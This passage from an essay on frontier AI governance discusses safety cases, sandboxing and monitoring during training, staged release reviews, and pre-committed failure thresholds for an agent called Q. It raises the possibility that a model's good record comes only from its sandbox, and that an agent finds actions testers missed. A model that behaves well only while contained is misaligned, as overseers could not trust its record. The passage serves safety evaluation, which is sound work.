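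The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, also covers that use. The company now says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on the model's alignment as it gains access to more systems. Each of these moves loosens a limit. A test that loosens the same limits one at a time would therefore be most useful just before each review, when it could show whether the model's good record came from the learned policy itself or from the sandbox.

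Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model. In Westover's view, companies under strong pressure to continue, and without a mature science of risk assessment, would carry on with dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Westover also compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected.

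The objection is much stronger for AI agents than for vans. Engineers can count a van's collisions in a simulator, and they know roughly what a van can do. An agent may find an action that no tester thought of, so a test with no failures is weak evidence of safety. But 18 failures in 200 runs would still be a good reason to stop under almost any theory of risk.

Formal rules for frontier AI are still some way off. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute offers to help develop practices that could later inform technical standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements. For now, developers mostly decide for themselves which test result would stop a release. They should write down that threshold before the test, because after months of work on Q, they would be tempted to explain away 18 failures.
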